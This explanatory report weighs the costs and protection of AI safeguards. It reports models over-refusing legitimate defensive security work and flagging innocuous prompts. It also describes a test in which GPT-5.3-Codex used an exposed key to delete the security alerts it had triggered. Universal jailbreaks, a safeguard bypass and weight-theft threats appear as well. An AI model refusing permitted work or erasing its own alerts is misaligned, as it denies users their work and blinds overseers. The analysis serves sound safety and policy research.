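Most of the developer's work and expense is in setting up the scheme, which means designing the checks, hiring reviewers and building the controls that switch on access for each user. OpenAI could reuse many of these from GPT-5.3-Codex for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic didn't make Glasswing's members get approved again for the models they already used. As with a reused classifier, reusing the scheme lets the developer restrict the next model on weaker evidence. But users who fail the checks or never apply lose just as much each time a model is restricted.

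## Costs that the running price of a safeguard leaves out

Anthropic's latest published classifier system adds roughly 1% to computing costs and flags about 0.05% of exchanges. Neither figure includes the time users lose to false alarms or the work of keeping the system running. Storing conversations and checking identities add further burdens, mostly on people who have done nothing wrong.

### How many flags are correct

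Suppose a service handles one billion exchanges and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, or 500,000. If 100 exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 90, about 0.02% of the flags are correct and the other 499,910 are false alarms. The share is tiny because harmful exchanges are so rare. With 10,000 harmful exchanges and the same catch rate, 1.8% of the 500,000 flags would be correct.

The burden of those false alarms depends on what the developer does with a flagged request. If it blocks the request and each user loses five minutes rewording it or looking elsewhere, users lose about 41,700 hours in total. If a weaker model answers instead, and does as well as the original model nine times out of ten, about 50,000 people get a worse answer. If an employee spends five minutes reviewing each flag, the developer needs more than 20 full-time reviewers for a year and spends about 460 hours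 for each harmful exchange it confirms. Few developers would spend that much time reviewing every flag, so human review makes sense mainly for accounts that trigger many flags.

A classifier can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. In this example, there are about 5,550 false alarms for every harmful exchange caught. If each false alarm costs a user $1 in time, the classifier is worth those false alarms when each catch prevents more than $5,550 of expected harm. The expected harm from serious help with a biological weapon would easily exceed that, but the expected harm from help with a common hacking script might not.

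### Who gets the false alarms

Refusals of legitimate requests are a greater burden on professions that have to discuss dangerous things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the language models refused 12.2% of them. Refusals were most common for some of the most important defensive work.

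| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without that explanation. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation the researchers suggest is that attackers often make the same claim, so the models had learned to associate it with attacks. A developer that wants to treat defenders differently therefore needs to verify who they are outside the conversation.

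The study tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. It measured refusals that developers had trained into the models, not blocks by separate classifiers, and it counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a 2026 system blocks defenders. The uneven pattern probably still holds, since Google DeepMind's probes also flagged harmless security requests far more often than ordinary coding requests.

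More recent evidence comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its main index, a weaker model answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's place. The safeguards stopped about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from another tester, Vals AI. These tests contain far more science and security than ordinary conversations do, so they reflect a specialist's experience better than a typical user's.

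Vals AI's results also show how much fallback reduces the effect of refusals. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the weaker model answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. A scientist with fallback switched on would have lost little on questions of this kind.

Outside testers could not measure what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and Anthropic had not released Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to the public. So a safeguard adopted because a developer is unsure about a model can make it harder for others to find out whether the model was wrongly designated as dangerous.

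Individual reports show that the classifiers affected requests unrelated to weapons. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who complained that Fable flagged the word "cancer". Another user reported that Fable refused to edit a security architect's résumé. These anecdotes can't show how often such errors happened, because people who got an ordinary answer had no reason to report it.

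OpenAI's users have made similar complaints. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) counts dozens of reports of false alarms in the public issue tracker for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber describes noticing slower and different answers, then finding from the logs that GPT-5.2 had replaced the newer model. A person who doesn't notice such a switch may fail to check the poorer work, or blame the newer model for it.

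OpenAI warns that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work while it calibrates them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells people to expect high fallback rates even though Fable can help with routine security tasks.

### What changed after users complained

Complaints led Anthropic to change one of Fable 5's safeguards, the one users could not see. It weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300,000 exchanges in a billion. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic agreed to change the safeguard the next day, though it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

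The small share of traffic affected by the policy was a poor measure of its harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. People who accept that argument will be more suspicious of the next safeguard, even if it does much more good.

It is harder to tell how much complaints influenced later changes. Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow its classifiers, so its August update to the biology safeguards might have come without complaints. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to customer feedback. The company claimed that its cyber safeguards now intervened about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool.

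That fall does not mean the classifier became 60% more accurate, because Anthropic had also started to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, work it had previously blocked. Both changes helped defenders, but allowing more work can also help attackers, which better accuracy does not necessarily do.

In June, pressure from the US government led Anthropic to accept more false alarms. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, users put up with extra false alarms to block a technique that gave attackers no unique advantage.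 The company had an interest in playing down the bypass, but the episode shows that a developer's incentives don't always favour fewer false alarms.

### The work of keeping a classifier running

A classifier also needs people to maintain it. Engineers have to build it into the systems that serve the model, keep it fast and cheap, and adapt it whenever those systems change. Other staff deal with customers whose work it interrupts and decide which of them to exempt. Someone must also make sure that companies offering the model on their own platforms apply the same rules. Much of this work falls to people in different departments who are busy with other work and may disagree about what is dangerous.

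Exemptions alone require vetting and monitoring. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it checked the legitimacy, security and record of following its rules of each applicant for an exemption, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It then monitored the organisations it had exempted, so that it could switch the classifier back on if they misused the model.

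Partner platforms add delay as well as work. The biology update of August 2026 reached Anthropic's own apps first and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms later. A customer who used Fable through one of those platforms could keep getting false alarms that Anthropic had already fixed in its own apps.

New attacks also add work. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat. In June 2026, it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of important jailbreaks.

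Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from several other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. The company's accounts would include their salaries, but not the value of the projects they left. An employee who advised on the company's safety policy has said he is unsure whether protection against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons was worth all the effort and priority it received. But he thought the policy had got people across the company to do work they would otherwise have neglected.

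### The cost of protecting the weights

Classifiers are of little use if someone steals the model's weights and runs a copy without them. ASL-3 therefore also included security measures, designed mainly to stop criminals, terrorist groups and other attackers without a state's full resources. Anthropic put these measures into effect along with the classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of more than 100 new controls.

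One of Anthropic's safeguards requires employees who need access to a model's weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which soon expires. Another lets only approved software run on company devices. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some code changes, though it did not expect these reviews to slow its engineers significantly.

A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. This works because the weights are very large. If they took up one terabyte and a thief could copy only one megabyte a second, for example, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the developer time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary. To build it, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect other attacks.

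Anthropic did not publish the cost of these measures. In its standard, it expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and 5.2% did in May 2025, including people in related roles. A company holding valuable software and customer data would have employed some of them anyway. But the figure leaves out the time other employees spend waiting for approvals and the cost to partner companies of matching Anthropic's controls.

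The policy adviser later worried that, by concentrating on protecting weights and limiting outgoing data, the company had neglected many small, less glamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks. He still thought the limits on outgoing data were probably worthwhile and the growth in security staff was beneficial. If he is right, ASL-3 displaced basic protection that the same people could have provided.

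A developer can reuse most security controls for its next model, much as it can reuse a classifier's training data. It needs those controls even if it withholds a model, because thieves can steal unreleased weights. Security therefore adds to the cost of designating a model as dangerous, but it hardly affects the choice between withholding the model and releasing it with a classifier.

### Privacy and exclusion

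Monitoring for patterns of misuse means keeping the conversations of people who are not suspected of anything. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 covered even businesses that had previously stored nothing with the company. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company will log all employee access to this data, delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and use it only for safety. Those uses include finding and correcting false alarms, so some loss of privacy helps reduce another of the safeguard's drawbacks.

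Promises of this kind limit what the developer does with the data, but not necessarily what a government can demand. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and potential government visibility have become "adjacent concepts". People who fear that someone may read their conversations might avoid legitimate but sensitive subjects. A law firm or hospital may be unable to use the model if its confidentiality duties forbid the storage.

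Identity checks that collect passports or company documents make whoever stores them a target for thieves. A developer can stop the checks at any time, but it cannot recover documents that have leaked. The earlier argument that reversible safeguards need less evidence is therefore weaker when applied to the risk of a leak.

Some people lose access without failing a check. In 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions from its classifiers to organisations it had an established relationship with. That is a sensible way to limit risk when few reviewers are available, but independent researchers, students and new companies usually have no such relationship.

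Safeguards can also exclude people by nationality. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until July 1. A better identity system would have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have required collecting more information about them and would still have excluded everyone else.

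When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic at first offered it only to some US organisations, while working with the government to give others access. Such a restriction also harms security, because hospitals and power companies outside the United States run much of the same software as American ones and have to defend it against the same attackers without the model.

### The action threshold with the full costs

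In the running example, the expected harm L is 1,000, and the classifier prevents 60% of it at a cost of 1. Suppose that cost covers only running the classifier. If false alarms cost users another 4, maintenance and support cost 3, and the privacy lost by storing conversations is valued at 2, the full cost is 10. The action threshold then rises from 0.17% (1/600) to 1.7% (10/600).

The access scheme from the same example prevents 85% of the harm. It cost 22, which already included the benefits that excluded users lose. Adding 8 for stored documents, delays and reviewers' work brings this to 30. The cost of withholding stays at 100. On these illustrative figures, the best choices are:

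| Best choice | With the original costs | With the full costs |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | Below 0.17% | Below 1.7% |
| Classifier | 0.17% to 8.4% | 1.7% to 8% |
| Staged access | 8.4% to 78% | 8% to 70% |
| Withholding | Above 78% | Above 70% |

The hidden costs weaken the case for acting much more when the probability of danger is very low than when it is modest. A developer that thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is dangerous should use the classifier according to the original figures, but do nothing according to the new ones. At 5%, the classifier is the best choice under both sets of figures.

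The amount of legitimate work a safeguard blocks matters more than any of the other costs. If the classifier's false alarms cost 40 rather than 4, its full cost is 46 and its threshold is 7.7%. Staged access would then cost less and prevent more harm, so the classifier would not be the best choice at any probability. The classifier is the best choice over some range of probabilities only if its full cost is below about 21.

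A designation that triggers several measures also needs more evidence than one that triggers only the cheapest. Suppose a framework requires weight security costing another 20 whenever it requires the classifier. Together they cost 30, and the threshold would be 5% if the security prevented no additional harm. Preventing theft would lower the threshold, but it would fall to 1.7% only if the security was worth its own cost at that probability. A developer that can decide on the two measures separately could switch on the classifier first and wait for better evidence before paying for the security.

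### What the same users would lose if the developer withheld the model

Developers can reduce many of these burdens, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Anthropic has also eased the retention rule with a system, which it worked on with more than 100 customers, that lets businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage. By default, businesses that use it will also carry out any human review.

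These improvements take time and may reach the people who need them most last. The August update did little for virologists and drug designers, and in September Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a separate access programme for life scientists.

Defenders of broad safeguards can also point out that these users would be no better off if the model were withheld. A biologist whose requests all go to a weaker model is in much the same position as if Anthropic had never released Fable, while programmers and lawyers can use it. The total loss from false alarms is a small part of what everyone would lose if the model were withheld. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while hindering others, but it would have had the same advantage if it had withheld Fable.

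Comparing a safeguard with withholding the model does not excuse all of the safeguard's drawbacks. Withholding a model doesn't mislead anyone or require users to hand over their documents or conversations. Fable's hidden limit could have left researchers relying on answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

It also assumes that the developer would otherwise have withheld the model. In the example, a developer with no safeguards available would release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. For that model's users, every false alarm is an additional burden. The classifier would still be worthwhile at its full cost of 10, since it prevents an expected harm of 30, but the very broad version would not be worthwhile at 46.

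## How much protection the safeguards give

The running example assumes that a classifier prevents 60% of the expected harm, but nobody appears to have measured this share, e, for a safeguard in use. The usual evidence for a high e is a count of blocked test prompts, so e is the least well-supported number in the argument. A developer can narrow the range for p by testing the model, and can estimate much of C from its bills and refusal rates. A rough figure for L is often enough to justify adding a low-cost safeguard.

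### From blocked prompts to averted attacks

Suppose a classifier stops 95% of harmful requests in a test. An attacker whose request fails can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that stops one request will probably stop similar ones. But attackers learn from their failures, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it.

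Attackers can also switch to an equally capable but less protected model. The harm then happens anyway, which lowers e unless the developer has already excluded it from L.

However, a harmful answer that gets through does not always lead to harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk. The answer may be wrong, or a novice may be unable to use it. A classifier that blocks 95% of test prompts could therefore prevent much more or much less than 95% of the harm.

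### Novices and skilled groups

The value of e also depends on who the attackers are. Suppose a classifier prevents 90% of the harm that novices would cause with a model and 20% of the harm that skilled groups would cause. If novices account for 60% of the expected harm, e is 62%. If a more capable model mainly helps skilled groups, so that novices account for only 20%, e falls to 34%, even though the classifier is as effective against each group as before.

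Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a separate threshold for each of these groups. The first required the protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require a stronger standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet described.

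A state programme can get past safeguards that stop most novices. But it also has its own experts, so a model that greatly increases what a novice can do may add little to what the programme can already do. Weak protection against states is therefore tolerable only while the model gives them little help.

### What ASL-3 aimed to stop

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it limited both the misuse and the thefts that the standard covered.

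| Danger | ASL-3 aimed to stop | ASL-3 did not aim to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the model | Universal jailbreaks that give extended help with weapons work | Jailbreaks that are not universal, single facts that are easy to find, and harms unrelated to these weapons |
| Theft of the weights | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that process the weights, and untargeted state-backed attacks | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request that access |

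At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic based the limits on misuse partly on advice from biosecurity experts. They said that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, and that an AI model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period. One leaked fact would therefore make little difference. Anthropic also thought a jailbreak was unlikely to help an attacker if it made the model much less capable.

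This reasoning is sound for biological weapons, but it would not apply well to hacking, where a single working exploit can be enough for an attack. Even for biology, it assumes that attackers cannot easily combine several narrow jailbreaks into something as useful as a universal one. Anthropic expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to keep improving its protections in response.

### The dispute over insiders

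Anthropic introduced the exclusion of insiders with access to the weights on May 14, 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, by amending a footnote to its policy. Previously, the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic calls this a minor revision in its change log.

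A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Critics objected that outsiders did not know how many employees this included, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. They also argued that criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If so, a company that isn't protected against misuse of its employees' access is also poorly protected against those groups.

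The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. They had no proof and acknowledged that temporary measures might have kept the company in compliance.

According to the critics' summary, Anthropic reasoned that theft contributes little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, and that the dangers of a model able to replace junior AI researchers do not depend on theft. The critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for another purpose and that it could then spread to amateurs. They considered theft especially serious for a model that could speed up AI research, because a less careful developer might use the stolen model.

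For amateurs, Anthropic's argument holds if theft is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody steals the weights and that the copies reach everyone the classifier would have stopped. In the running example, e falls from 60% to 54%, which matters less than an ordinary error in estimating how well the classifier works. At a 50% chance of theft, e would be 30%. The number of employees with access affects that chance, so the critics were right to ask for that number. The excluded employees still faced some controls, including the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights.

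### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute works with AI developers to test their safeguards by attacking them. By December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Almost all the protection therefore came from the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

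That effort varied greatly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, compared different kinds of request to the same model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported a newer result for hacking.

| System | Subject | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
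| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Model discussed in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The testers used an already public weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a generous reading, since the comparison covers two systems on one of the best-defended subjects. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and subjects one measures. Even within a single subject, models answered some malicious requests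 without any jailbreak.

The hacking result suggests that protection has improved outside biology, since six hours is much longer than ten minutes. But the two times come from different models and may reflect different standards of success.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. Using data from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that the scores explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model will protect the next one equally well. Davies found models with public weights about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

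How much of an obstacle seven hours of expert work is depends on the attacker. A state-backed group could assign someone to it for a day. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who can copy a published one needs hardly any time. Expert hours may also overstate the effort that well-equipped attackers need, since the institute announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

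Even so, the institute thinks that imperfect safeguards can give governments and defenders time to prepare. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so somebody will eventually offer that ability without protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay this. On that view, e depends on the period it covers. A classifier might prevent most of the harm in a model's first year but very little of the harm from the same ability three years later.

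### Scaling harm by form of release

Anterola and colleagues scale the harm from cyberattacks by an exposure factor, which measures each form of release against a public interface. They calculate it as

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can reach the model. The next two terms cover how much of the model's ability they can use and how intensively. Detection failure is the chance that nobody notices the misuse, and leakage covers routes around the controls, such as theft. An exposure of 5% corresponds to an e of 95%.

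Several mediocre barriers can together give strong protection because their effects multiply. If 20% of attackers get in, keep 80% of the model's ability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time, exposure is 4% of what it would be without the barriers, before accounting for leakage. But attackers who get past one barrier are probably better than average at getting past the next, so this calculation is too optimistic unless each factor is estimated for the attackers who passed the earlier barriers.

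The paper gives values for five levels of attacker. Three of them are shown below.

| Form of release | Low-skill attackers | Organised ransomware and data-theft groups | State-level attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| Public interface | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public interface with safety filters | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Access for approved users | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
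| Internal use only | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The values for approved users are lower for states than for novices, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer. In the values for safety filters, however, the filters prevent a larger share of the harm from states than from low-skill attackers, which is surprising if experts are better at getting past filters. This is possibly because a phishing email looks much like ordinary business writing, so a filter has little to detect.

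Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year with a public interface, $39.3 billion with safety filters added (implying an e of about 42%), and $0.32 billion with access restricted to approved users. To bring the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, which means preventing about 98.5% of the harm. In the running example, the classifier prevents 60% and the access scheme 85%.

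The 1.5% target is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of global cybercrime, which spans a factor of ten. The $1 billion benchmark comes from laws about single incidents, while the paper adds up a year of mostly small ones. The harm estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. Even if those benefits cancelled all the harm from the two lowest levels of attacker, about $18 billion of harm would remain.

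The exposure factors have even less support. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how well each form of release works, and they describe the factors as "uncited author priors", or their own starting guesses. They recommend treating the results as targets for auditors. Their figures show how much protection restricted access would have to provide, but not that any existing scheme provides it.

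### Showing that a cheap safeguard is enough

Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence and have testers attack them. It also had to show that it could repair weaknesses quickly and specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable. The same criteria applied when another company hosted the model. But the standard set no minimum number of testing hours and no pass mark, because Anthropic thought these should depend on how well it could monitor and respond to misuse. That is a reasonable technical argument, but the lack of fixed thresholds left Anthropic to judge whether its own protection was adequate.

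Outsiders could check a developer's claim about its safeguards more easily if the developer first stated precisely which threat they are meant to stop. A claim to stop "misuse" is too vague to test. A more precise claim might describe a person with a science degree, no specialist help and six months to work on a known biological weapon. Evidence that the safeguards stop this person would be little guide to whether they would stop a state laboratory.

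The developer could then set a required level of effort, such as 200 hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak. This level should exceed what the stated attacker could manage or pay for. The UK institute's testers needed only a little over seven hours for the later of the two systems they compared, so that system would fail.

People outside the company should carry out the test. One failed attack is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Even if 20 independent teams each spent 200 hours and none succeeded, up to 14% of similar teams might still succeed (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 60 teams, the limit would be about 5%. Anterola and colleagues similarly note that two successes in ten attempts at a capability test are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

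Auditors cannot test an access scheme by attacking the classifier, so Anterola and colleagues want them to measure how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often attackers take over accounts or escape monitoring, and whether attackers can buy access through someone else. Developers hold most of this information, so auditors would need to see their records.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which replaced version 3.3 in July, includes a section on external review of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, can request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewing a report still gives weaker evidence of how well the safeguards work than testing them with attacks.

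None of these tests gives an exact value for e, but the developer may only need to show that e exceeds a minimum. In the running example, that minimum is 46% when the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

The developer should also commit to a repair time, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Suppose a new jailbreak becomes public every 60 days and makes the classifier useless until it is fixed. If repairs take three days, the classifier is useless 5% of the time and e falls from 60% to 57%. If they take 30 days, e falls to 30%. Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret can last much longer, so the developer also needs monitoring that can find them.

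Repairing safeguards quickly protects better against attackers who need a model's help for a long time. Someone who needs months of help with a biological weapon gains little if a safeguard fails for three days, but a hacker may need only an afternoon. For hacking, a developer therefore needs stronger evidence that attackers will rarely get past the safeguards.

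## How developers have designated models on incomplete evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designated models as dangerous without being able to show that they were. In three early cases, they added classifiers, monitoring and access checks, and still released the model. Their decisions mostly fit the rule that less burdensome measures need less evidence, although OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is harder to explain.

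The table also includes GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI did not designate in cybersecurity, for comparison with its successor.

| Model | Evidence at the time | Developer's wording | Response | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | People wrote much better weapon plans with its help, but other biology tests were mixed | "unable to rule out" the need for stronger safeguards | Classifiers for weapons requests, tighter security for the weights | Extra computing, some false alarms, more than 100 security controls |
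| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Results similar to those of an earlier model, plus new tools | No "definitive evidence", but "a precautionary approach" | Refusals and expert review of flagged biology requests | Refusals of ambiguous biology requests, reviewers' time |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Strong hacking results that OpenAI considered too inconsistent | "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity" | Existing training and monitoring | None from a cyber designation |
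| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, with mixed results from an outside laboratory | "cannot rule out the possibility" | Monitoring, a weaker model for some requests, identity checks | Delayed access for software developers, false alarms for security workers |

### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times the control group's score. Every participant still made critical errors.

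Anthropic had decided that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out needing the stronger protections called ASL-3. That caution seems justified. Anthropic reported the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If this margin describes the uncertainty in the average, the true factor could be from about 1.7 to 5.3, even with no error in the score for Opus 4.

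Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than an older Claude model. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

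Anthropic did not designate every model with an unclear result. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the same virology exercises, between the two thresholds, and the company judged that the model did not need ASL-3. Anthropic based the decision on an overall judgement about several tests, so an outsider could not have predicted it from any one of them.

Anthropic's rules at least covered cases where that overall judgement was uncertain. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required the stronger safeguards unless there was a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. It also saw an advantage in developing, testing and refining them before they became necessary. This advantage remains even if the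 designation is mistaken, because the practice makes the safeguards cheaper and better for the next model.

### ChatGPT agent and the models that followed

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model could do this but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protection. His reasoning resembles the cost argument, since he supported safeguards without waiting for proof.

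OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent even though *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on the model's safety tests, concluded that it performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. OpenAI later described ChatGPT agent as its first deployment at this level in biology, which implies that it had not designated o3. OpenAI may have treated the two models differently because ChatGPT agent had tools that created new risks, including a terminal where it could run commands, or because OpenAI had become more cautious about much the same evidence.

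OpenAI then repeated the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and kept treating later models in the series as High in biology. By February 2026 the evidence was still mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but scored below the median expert at finding errors in published laboratory protocols. Carrying a designation over is reasonable when each model is roughly as capable as the last, but nobody has to make the original case again, so a mistaken designation could last through several generations.

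### GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI ran the same kinds of cyber test on two models released less than two months apart and designated only the second. The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do so at scale. It matched one benchmark to each skill.

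GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to reach the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), though the company expected models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests. The table compares OpenAI's reported results for the two models on these tests and on those of Irregular, the outside laboratory.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
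|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| OpenAI: exploiting known kinds of flaw in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: attacks on an emulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

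The web-application test was the one OpenAI associated with consistency, but its score rose by only three points, or about three more successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts each). The clear improvement came in the emulated network, but a model passed a scenario there if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the result shows what the model can do at its best but little about how reliably it can do it.

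OpenAI also considered how GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. In one scenario, earlier models had needed to be given the exact memory addresses to attack, but this model worked out the whole attack itself. In another, it found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. However, it solved none of the problems in a separate Irregular test of long, multi-stage attacks. The two models therefore seem closer in capability than the labels "High" and "not High" suggest. Because low-cost safeguards were available, OpenAI did not need to be sure whether the model met the "High" threshold.

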